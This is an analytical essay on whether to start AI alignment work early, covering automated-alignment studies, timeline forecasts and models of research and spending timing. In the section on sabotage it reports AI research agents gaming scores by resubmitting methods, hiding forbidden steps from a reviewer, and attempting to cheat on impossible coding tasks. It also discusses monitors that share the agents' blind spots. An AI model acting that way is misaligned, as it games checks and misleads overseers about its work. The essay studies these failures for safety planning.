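The best evidence that AI could shorten alignment research comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Research agents built from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, one at a time. These included deception, reward hacking, jailbreaks and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score.

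Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a shared survey of the literature, wrote up a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received its scores. It then tried again with access to the other agents' results. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

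Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score for each failure was the geometric mean of the gaps closed on its benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting a hard one. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. They also improved scores on another benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

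Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

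Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which random variation inflates. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers with more time and resources might have done better. They also do not conclude that human ideas are useless, since every agent had read the same human-written literature.

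In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten failures and does not show that the model was as well aligned overall as the released version. They also did not test whether the improvements in their study survive long training on other tasks.

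This is strong evidence that people can find a promising fix in days for a failure they already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about how long it takes to discover the failure, build the benchmarks and establish that the fix works in real use.

### The same AI model on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, but gave them no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper, which the original authors then graded.

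The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

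The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents' reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly just added caveats, although the work needed rethinking. This suggests that AI systems may learn to judge research before they can do it well. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised good work or rejected everything.

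Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The two studies also differ in more than whether the AI had a score. Even so, one AI model found good methods when it could use a benchmark to see what worked, but made poor choices when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress.

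### What has to be true for waiting to work

Automated research can start only after someone can measure the failure, and some failures have no benchmark yet. If people need eighteen months to recognise such a failure and build good tests for it, a two-year window leaves six months for everything else. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment then takes much longer than half an hour. AI might be able to build the tests as well. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, but nobody would have examples of a failure that stays hidden until it does harm.

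People must also be able to check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice.

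Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden aim in a model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rest on one theory of how models behave, and all miss the aim if that theory is false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the aim is about 10%, a hundred times higher. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share such a weakness. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, and his co-authors say that existing methods, including debate, do not yet handle evidence that is connected in this way.

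Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and relativity theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues answer that physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, whereas a wrong judgement about a powerful AI could lead to its release. Joe Carlsmith gives a more hopeful reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that the difficulty of checking AI's work also slows its use in other valuable research, so many people will try to solve the problem. But he adds that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that a solution may come too late for alignment.

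The same AI can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. If both kinds of research go ten times faster, a six-year lead time shrinks to about seven months, but a two-year warning window also shrinks to about ten weeks. Waiting becomes more attractive only if alignment research speeds up more than capability research.

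One reason alignment work might not go faster later is that its methods are harder to test safely than capability methods. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, gives an example of capability work that can be tested safely: training an AI to make money, first with pretend investments and then with real ones. Nobody can test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligence and correcting it after a catastrophe. A commenter replied that AI has improved continuously, with small gaps between models, and that people also find it hard to align AI without a measurable goal. If the gaps stay small, researchers can fairly test methods for the next model on the current one.

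*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to estimate which will come first. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then combined these ratings with ratings from several AI models. Capability research was rated easier to speed up, averaging 6.45 against 5.21 for safety research.

Safety research scored much lower on clear feedback (about 3.4 against 7.5) but much higher on being limited by labour instead of computing power (about 8.1 against 4.5). These two factors carry the most weight and almost cancel out, so most of the gap comes from how much original insight the work needs, how much companies want to automate it, and the danger that a misaligned AI would sabotage it. The result is fragile, because doubling the weight on the computing-power factor would shrink the gap from 1.24 points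 to about 0.14. The author spent about a week on the estimate and asks readers to take it lightly.

The last obstacle is the danger of sabotage. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it got a lucky score, but some agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

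Models may also cheat more on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Many open questions in alignment may be more like those tasks than like a benchmark with a clear score. The attack on Hugging Face shows that cheating can also do damage outside the research.

*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of the total. "Quite optimistically", he says, safety researchers might have one year with AI that makes them three times faster and another with AI that makes them ten times faster. They might lose half the benefit to delays in adopting the AI, safety precautions and the special difficulty of speeding up safety work. Those two years would then yield six additional effective years, exactly the lead time in the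 running example. Waiting could therefore succeed on optimistic assumptions, but with almost no margin and only if the fast AI is available when the failure appears.

### Early work that makes later automation more useful

Greenblatt's estimate also implies that preparation could add about three effective years if it let researchers lose a quarter of the benefit instead of half. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating processes that people have already designed from automating research itself. It argues that people can automate many safety processes now, but that current AI probably can't take over the rest. Teams that build automated processes early can plug in better models later and will already have found the faults in their tools.

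Benchmarks are probably the most useful preparation, because they turn a verbal description of a failure into a score an agent can improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the resulting method did not carry over to others, so each failure needs several tests from different sources, plus one that the agents never see. Deliberately training small models to show the failure also helps, because it gives researchers something to measure before the failure appears on its own.

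Automated researchers can also benefit from published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run of each kind is weak evidence. A field that has published little would give automated researchers less to build on. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* therefore recommends that safety researchers also publish their failed experiments and detailed proposals for work they have no time to do.

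Methods for checking research done by AI are harder to postpone, because people need them before they can trust anything the automated researchers produce. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on finished research projects whose results it has not seen, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them with AI's help. They also want to know when an AI that does well on tasks people can check will do equally well on tasks people cannot check.

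The case for starting early is weakest for routine engineering. Agents in both 2026 studies could already write the code and run the experiments, so a researcher who spends the lead time on implementation is doing the work most likely to take little human effort later.

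## How does uncertainty about timelines change the case?

Past methods give a rough idea of the lead time L, which is how long a project will take. The time to need T, the number of years until a method must work, is far less certain, because forecasts of when AI will transform the world range from next year to the next century. The chance that transformative AI might arrive early lowers the value of long projects, which may not finish in time, but raises the value of quick ones, because only people working now could prepare for it.

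### The current forecasts

The shortest forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with inside access estimated that the company's research was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

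Outsiders can't easily check this revision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

Ramez Naam, a sceptic of the short forecasts, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In these data, AI completes much shorter research tasks than the benchmark trends predict. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable detail. His evidence and METR's therefore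 mostly describe different companies, and both could be right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a position between the two camps and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Forecasters' dates can shift by three years in three months, which is another reason for caution about basing a plan on them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. In August the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Brendan Halstead gave a 60% probability of an automated coder by January 2030. By November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about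 2030 to 2027.

Forecasters also predict different events. Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A company could automate its own research well before that happens, so his later date partly reflects the different event he is forecasting. A post on the blog Multiplier gives Ryan Greenblatt's rough dates for the full automation of AI research.

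| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt, in Multiplier | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that transforms the world | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
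| Ege Erdil, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Forecasts on the site Metaculus have also shortened. Ord describes a chart on which its average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. He also cites surveys that asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined 80% intervals ran from years to centuries.

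Ord concludes that people should hold "broad timelines" instead of choosing between short and long ones. Many well-informed people disagree, so a narrow forecast assumes most of them are wrong. Forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought AI as good as the top human experts was most likely to arrive in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

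### What a long project loses

Suppose a method is worth B if it is in use before people need it, and nothing if it comes too late. A project that takes L years and starts today is then worth

B × P(T > L),

where P(T > L) is the probability that the need arises only after the project has finished. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if time were unlimited. Ord had once thought there was no time for another book, and this calculation changed his mind.

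Other projects and forecasts need only a rough version of the sum. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is m years away, then

P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m).

If the median timeline is m years, the chance that there is still time halves every m years. With Ord's median of 12 years, a five-year project keeps 75% of its value, close to his own figure of 80%. With Kokotajlo's March median of four years, it keeps 42%. A one-year median roughly matches the middle of the November forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

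| Median arrival | Value kept, 2-year project | Value kept, 5-year project | Value kept, 10-year project | Loss from starting the 5-year project a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.6 points |
| 4 years | 71% | 42% | 18% | 6.7 points |
| 12 years | 89% | 75% | 56% | 4.2 points |
| 19 years | 93% | 83% | 69% | 3.0 points |

To make up for the risk of finishing too late, a five-year project must be worth 1.3 times as much as a one-year project if the median timeline is 12 years, twice as much if it is four years and 16 times as much if it is one year. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. That guess is reasonable on his own forecast. But few projects are 16 times better than the alternative,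 so on the November forecast almost no five-year project would still be the best option.

The last column of the table measures urgency, which is different from value. With a one-year median, delaying a five-year project hardly matters, because it would almost certainly finish too late anyway. With a 19-year median, there is usually still time to start next year. Delay matters most when the median is about four years, slightly less than the length of the project. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to arrive in roughly the time the work takes, and weaker for those who expect it much sooner or much later.

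The formula treats the yearly chance as constant, which makes very late arrival too unlikely. With a 12-year median, it gives a 10% chance that AI takes more than 40 years, while Ord gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. A long tail helps long projects most when the median is short. In March, Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 37% chance that transformative AI would come after January 2033, compared with about 31% under the formula.

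Someone who can't decide between forecasts should average the chances of success under each one, rather than the dates. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a one-year median and a 12-year median. A five-year project keeps 3% of its value under the first and 75% under the second, for an average of 39%. If the funder averaged the medians instead, to get 6.5 years, the project would seem to keep 59%.

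In the same example, about 96% of the project's remaining value comes from the case in which AI is slow, so the project should be designed for the world of the 2030s. Ord warns that the leading companies and the core technology may have changed by 2035, since large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Work tied to the details of today's systems would lose relevance in the cases where a long project finishes in time.

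A deliberate slowdown would help long projects too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Suppose the median is one year and there is a 30% chance that companies or governments impose a pause that causes a two-year delay. A three-year project then has a 24% chance of finishing in time instead of 12.5%. Anyone who uses a fast forecast without adjusting for possible pauses underestimates the value of long projects.

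### Preparing for early or late AI

The effects of uncertainty described so far only reduce the value of work with a long lead time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found an effect that increases it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he asked whether researchers should prepare for AI that comes within 20 years or for AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now.

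His argument starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success then rises by 25 percentage points every time the total work grows tenfold:

chance of success = ln(x / 10) / ln(10,000),

where x is the number of researcher-years done by the time people need the solution. The gain from one extra year is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/x. After 100 researcher-years, one more adds about 0.11 percentage points. After 1,000 it adds about 0.011. These are diminishing returns in a precise form, in which ten times the work makes each extra unit worth a tenth as much.

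Cotton-Barratt then multiplies this gain by two other factors. Let p be the probability of facing a scenario, q the relevance of work done on it today, and R the total relevant work that it will have received by the time of need. An extra unit of work on that scenario is worth

p × q / R.

AI is less likely to arrive early than late (a smaller p). But if it does arrive early, there will be fewer years in which to work on alignment, so less work will be done in total (a smaller R) and each unit of work will count for more. Work done now is also probably more useful for early AI (a higher q), because nearer problems are easier to foresee.

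To compare the scenarios, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. The median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. The value of work on early AI, compared with work on late AI, is therefore

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

By this calculation, work on the less likely scenario is more than three times as valuable. The calculation assumes that work done today does not affect how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe.

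He therefore built another model with the opposite assumption, that work breeds more work. A paper may attract students, who write papers that attract more students. If the total work on a problem grows exponentially from what exists now, adding 1% today leaves the total 1% larger at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase raises the chance of success by the same amount whenever the need arises. One unit of work is a fraction 1/h of the work already done, h, so its value is p / h. The institute's median estimate was that late AI had already received three times as much work as early AI, which gives

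0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Now work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to an extra unit of work in the decades before late AI arrives. If it attracts no further work, it ends up as a tiny part of a large total, but if it does, its contribution grows along with the total. In the growth model, the relevance of today's work also stops mattering, because only the later work it attracts counts. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario is better to work on by several orders of magnitude, and he took the models as weak evidence for doing more work on early AI.

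His conclusion is suitably modest, given how widely the estimates ranged. In the direct model, work on early AI is worth 0.12 times as much as work on late AI if every quantity takes its lowest estimate, and 153 times as much if every quantity takes its highest. The result also falls from 3.3 to about 1 if progress grows with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, because a tenfold difference in total work then counts as a factor of only about 3.2.

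### The same models with the forecasts of 2026

Under Cotton-Barratt's 20-year cut-off, early AI means AI before 2035. Much of the present disagreement is about dates before then, so a nearer cut-off is more useful now. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years makes early AI 0.25 times as likely as late AI. Greenblatt's 25% by September 2028 makes it 0.33 times as likely, and the 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give for the period before 2028 makes it between 0.54 and 1.9 times as likely.

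The amount of work also needs a new estimate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, reports that the effective altruism community, whose donors have funded much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If all work on AI safety keeps growing at that rate, the total after 12 years will be between 2.6 and 9.3 times the total after two. The upper figure is close to the institute's figure of 10, so the table uses 10 and 2.6. It keeps the relevance factor at 1.5.

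The growth model depends on how past effort was split between early and late AI, and that balance may have reversed since 2015. Ord sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on early AI, though he is unsure because nobody can see everything they do. The last column therefore shows the result if early AI has already received three times as much work as late AI.

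| Forecast | Early AI means | Odds of early to late | Direct model, late AI gets 10 times the work | Direct model, late AI gets 2.6 times the work | Growth model, more past work on late AI | Growth model, more past work on early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Greenblatt | By September 2028 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low | Before 2028 | 0.54 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
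| Lifland and colleagues, high | Before 2028 | 1.9 | 28 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.62 |

Values above 1 favour work on early AI. In the direct model, this work is ahead or level on every forecast. In the growth model, the result depends more on the estimate of where past work went than on the date of AI. Changing that estimate moves every result by a factor of nine, more than the gap between Ord's forecast and the most alarming one. A survey of what the field has worked on would therefore help this comparison at least as much as another forecast.

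The table probably overstates the bonus for early AI, since "late" includes 2029 in the bottom two rows, when there would not yet be ten times as much work. More importantly, Cotton-Barratt's formulas assume that an extra unit of work is useful immediately. As of November 2026, a scenario in which AI arrives before 2028 leaves at most 14 months. A method that takes six years to mature contributes nothing in that scenario, however large the ratio in the table. The bonus for early AI therefore applies only to work that can finish in time, such as putting existing methods into use.

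### Is early work worth more?

The post on Multiplier tries to combine the probability and the value of work in one distribution. It starts from when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which may not be when the technology arrives. Greenblatt's rough split puts 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then gives extra weight to work aimed at the near term, because few people are doing it and the companies and techniques involved are already known. It multiplies the pre-2029 share by three and divides the post-2036 share by three. After rescaling to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

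The post gives the example of a master's degree that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective until 2036. Without the degree, the student works through all three periods, whose importance adds up to 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, the student misses the first period but is more effective in the other two, for a total of 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree narrowly wins. With the bonus for early work, the totals are about 87 without the degree and 60 with it. Skipping the degree becomes the better choice if early work is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the middle periods. The bonus's factor of three comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey and, according to the post, may be totally wrong.

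In the running example, a six-year method begun in January 2027 would be in use in January 2033, when 60% of the importance would still lie ahead on Greenblatt's split, or 32% with the bonus. For a two-year method, the figures are 85% and 56%. The six-year method therefore has to be 1.4 times as valuable as the two-year one without the bonus, and about 1.75 times with it. Both ratios are much smaller than the factor of 16 between a five-year and a one-year project under a one-year median. People who think that important choices will continue after powerful AI appears have much more reason to begin long projects.

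Forethought disputes that early work always has more effect. Its note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets money, skills and understanding grow, and at 10% to 25% a year these resources would be 2.1 to 6 times larger by 2035 than by 2027. Forethought also estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, focusing on 2027 makes sense only if a person could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one.

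Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but funders probably don't, since nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. Whether work should start now can therefore have a different answer for researchers than for funders.

### How fast to spend

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* was an early attempt to model how fast funders should spend. It modelled a donor who can invest money or spend it on safety research, once per decade. With a median date for AGI of about 2050, the best plan was to spend up to 3% of the money a year. With a ten-year median it was 5% a year, and with a 100-year median it was nothing for the first 50 years. The model left out lead time, because it assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale.

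Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, removed part of that simplification. In their model a single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers. Each year, research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget adds only 23% to that year's progress. It also goes out of date by about 3% a year, while influence halves in about 2.8 years. Together they determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly rises at first, then steeply, then levels off. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises the sum, over all future years, of

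(chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success if it does),

with a discount of 2% a year for other disasters and surprises. This is the P(T > L) calculation in a more general form, because work that comes too late for one year can still help if AGI arrives in a later one.

Cook and Corlouer found that the best average share of capital for a funder to spend each year from 2022 to 2030 depended on the median date for AGI and the difficulty of the problem. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

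| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success today) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%, which is below every entry. In most cases, the best plan did just 5% to 15% better than the simple rule of spending only the investment returns.

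The highest and lowest spending rates are both in the row for hard problems. If the problem is hard and timelines are long, early spending leaves the funder on the flat part of the curve, so it is better to save until the money can reach the steep part. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, there is no time to save. Within this model, Hanson's advice to invest now and spend later is correct only for long timelines, and even then the best rate is above zero.

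These results assume no final warning. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. With six months' notice and a tenth of the money available to spend, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it rose by 56%. The alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand. One likely cause is the model's assumption that research in the last months depends more on earlier research than on new money. Doubling the emergency budget increases this late research by only 3.5%, whereas doubling the research done before the alarm makes it 23% more productive.

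This effect is not robust, however. Cook later ran a simulation with random values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This simulation included an alarm, and Cook expected that removing it would probably raise the rates, the opposite of what the main model showed. The lower rates also suggest that the 35% figure came from one particular set of guesses.

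Cook and Corlouer acknowledged other limits of their model, and they consider the biggest to be that it leaves out research funded by others. It assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and that the returns to spending stay the same for decades. It also leaves out the possibility that better AI automatically speeds up safety research, which now matters a great deal. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reported thinking about some of them for no more than five minutes. It gives little weight to AGI arriving in the first few years, so it is not very useful for assessing a forecast of 2027.

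Their estimate of the money available in the wider community was about $32 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, within weeks of publication. The collapse exposed another weakness in their argument, which is that simple compound-interest calculations ignore the risk of losing savings. Completed research can't be lost in this way, though it can become irrelevant.

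### What better forecasts are worth

If timelines matter this much, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts first. Cook used the same model to estimate the benefit, comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. If a funder went from being certain of one forecast to being certain of the other, changing plans would raise the model's measure of success by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction of the switch. In an alternative model, which tracks people and skills as well as money, the gains were 18% and 45%.

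Smaller changes of mind were worth very little. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast hardly altered the best plan, because a funder who is that unsure already hedges. People who are nearly certain have the most to gain from studying timelines, especially those who are convinced that AI is close and are giving up future growth to prepare for it. Cook stressed that the results rest on his own guesses about the inputs.

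The November revision shows both sides of this. METR's report should change little for someone who already assigned a fair probability to 2027, but someone who had ruled it out needed to rewrite their plan. The new information came only about a year before the date it pointed to, so it could help people choose short projects but came too late for starting long ones.

### What uncertainty does and does not justify

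Ord writes that once an expert has explained the uncertainty to officials, they are likely to make the mistake of picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Advocates of early work could make the same mistake by choosing a forecast of 2038 because it leaves time for a favourite six-year project.

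The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord expects it to last until the events are very close, when only hasty and blunt responses remain, so waiting means settling for those. His argument is convincing for work that takes years. With a four-year median, delaying a five-year project by one year lowers its 42% chance of finishing in time by 6.7 percentage points. The argument is weaker for work that takes weeks, which people can often leave until they know more.

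Uncertainty about timelines justifies hedging. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society shift more effort towards early AI than its probability alone would suggest, because they are least prepared for it. He has the opposite worry about people already working on AI risk, who may neglect projects that take five years or more. A field can hedge in a way one person can't, by having different people work to different time horizons. Someone who is good at foundational research may do more by staying with it than by joining everyone else on a project for next year.

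Uncertainty about timelines also justifies care in how people talk about dates, since failed predictions damage credibility, as Hanson warned. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many people took the title AI 2027 as a firm prediction rather than the illustration it was meant to be. Advocates of early work would then lose their audience while a long project still had time to produce results.

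According to thezvi, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. A field that has only methods needing six years to develop fails if AI arrives in 2027, and a field that has only emergency measures fails if AI takes until 2038. The field therefore needs both long projects and quick measures, and how much to put into each depends on how well a particular piece of work can survive a change in the systems it was built for.

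## Which work is worth starting early, and which can wait?

A defence built for one type of AI system may be useless for the next, but trained researchers can change topic and savings can fund whatever work is needed. For this reason, Ord recommended in 2014 spending the early years on work that stays useful however the problem turns out, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later.

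### Ord's division of work

Ord thought three kinds of work gain from an early start.

- Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading for the right problem, and redirecting it if it isn't. The sooner a field changes direction, the less work it wastes.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or efficiency that last and need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end.
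- Growth means increasing the labour available later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought one early hour spent winning people over could produce a hundred hours of later work.

He guessed that specific research lost more than nine-tenths of its value by coming early, and he thought it plausible that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Together, the two guesses imply that early work on growth or direction could be worth about a hundred times as much as early specific research. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or collapse.

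Ord made exceptions for early specialist research that serves direction and growth. Such research can show whether a risk is credible and which part of it to study. It can also make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join, and it helps with fundraising, because people lose interest in a cause that stays abstract for too long. One commenter on the essay valued early research more highly, arguing that it teaches things theorising would not, and that it attracts researchers, whereas talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. The commenter added that an excellent AI researcher should do AI research, whatever is best for the average person.

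Recruiting takes time to produce results, just as research does. Suppose an hour of recruiting brings in one hour of committed labour, which then grows at the 10% to 25% a year that Forethought reported for the effective altruism community. At 25%, one hour becomes ten after about ten years and a hundred after 21. At 10%, that takes 24 and 48 years. If AI arrives in two years, the hour will have grown to at most 1.6 hours. A good recruiter may bring in far more than one hour for each hour spent, but Ord's advice clearly depended on the 25 to 35 years he expected to have.

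In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, republished the essay and asked readers whether the community should have invested more in growth over the past decade at the expense of research. Of the three people who explained their views, one leaned towards yes because the community still lacked the talent and influence that big problems demand, and had several times moved people away from successful recruiting. Another praised the School for Moral Ambition, a group that encourages Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The third thought that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the discussion than their arguments justify. None of them compared what extra growth would have achieved with what the research achieved, so the exchange shows little more than the opinions of a few members.

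The history of the methods is better evidence, but it is mixed. Thousands of papers on altered images produced defences of little use against attacks on chatbots, which fits Ord's argument. But Christiano and colleagues began specific research on human feedback in 2017, three years after Ord's essay, and companies were using the result in 2022. Following Ord's advice strictly would have meant spending those years recruiting instead.

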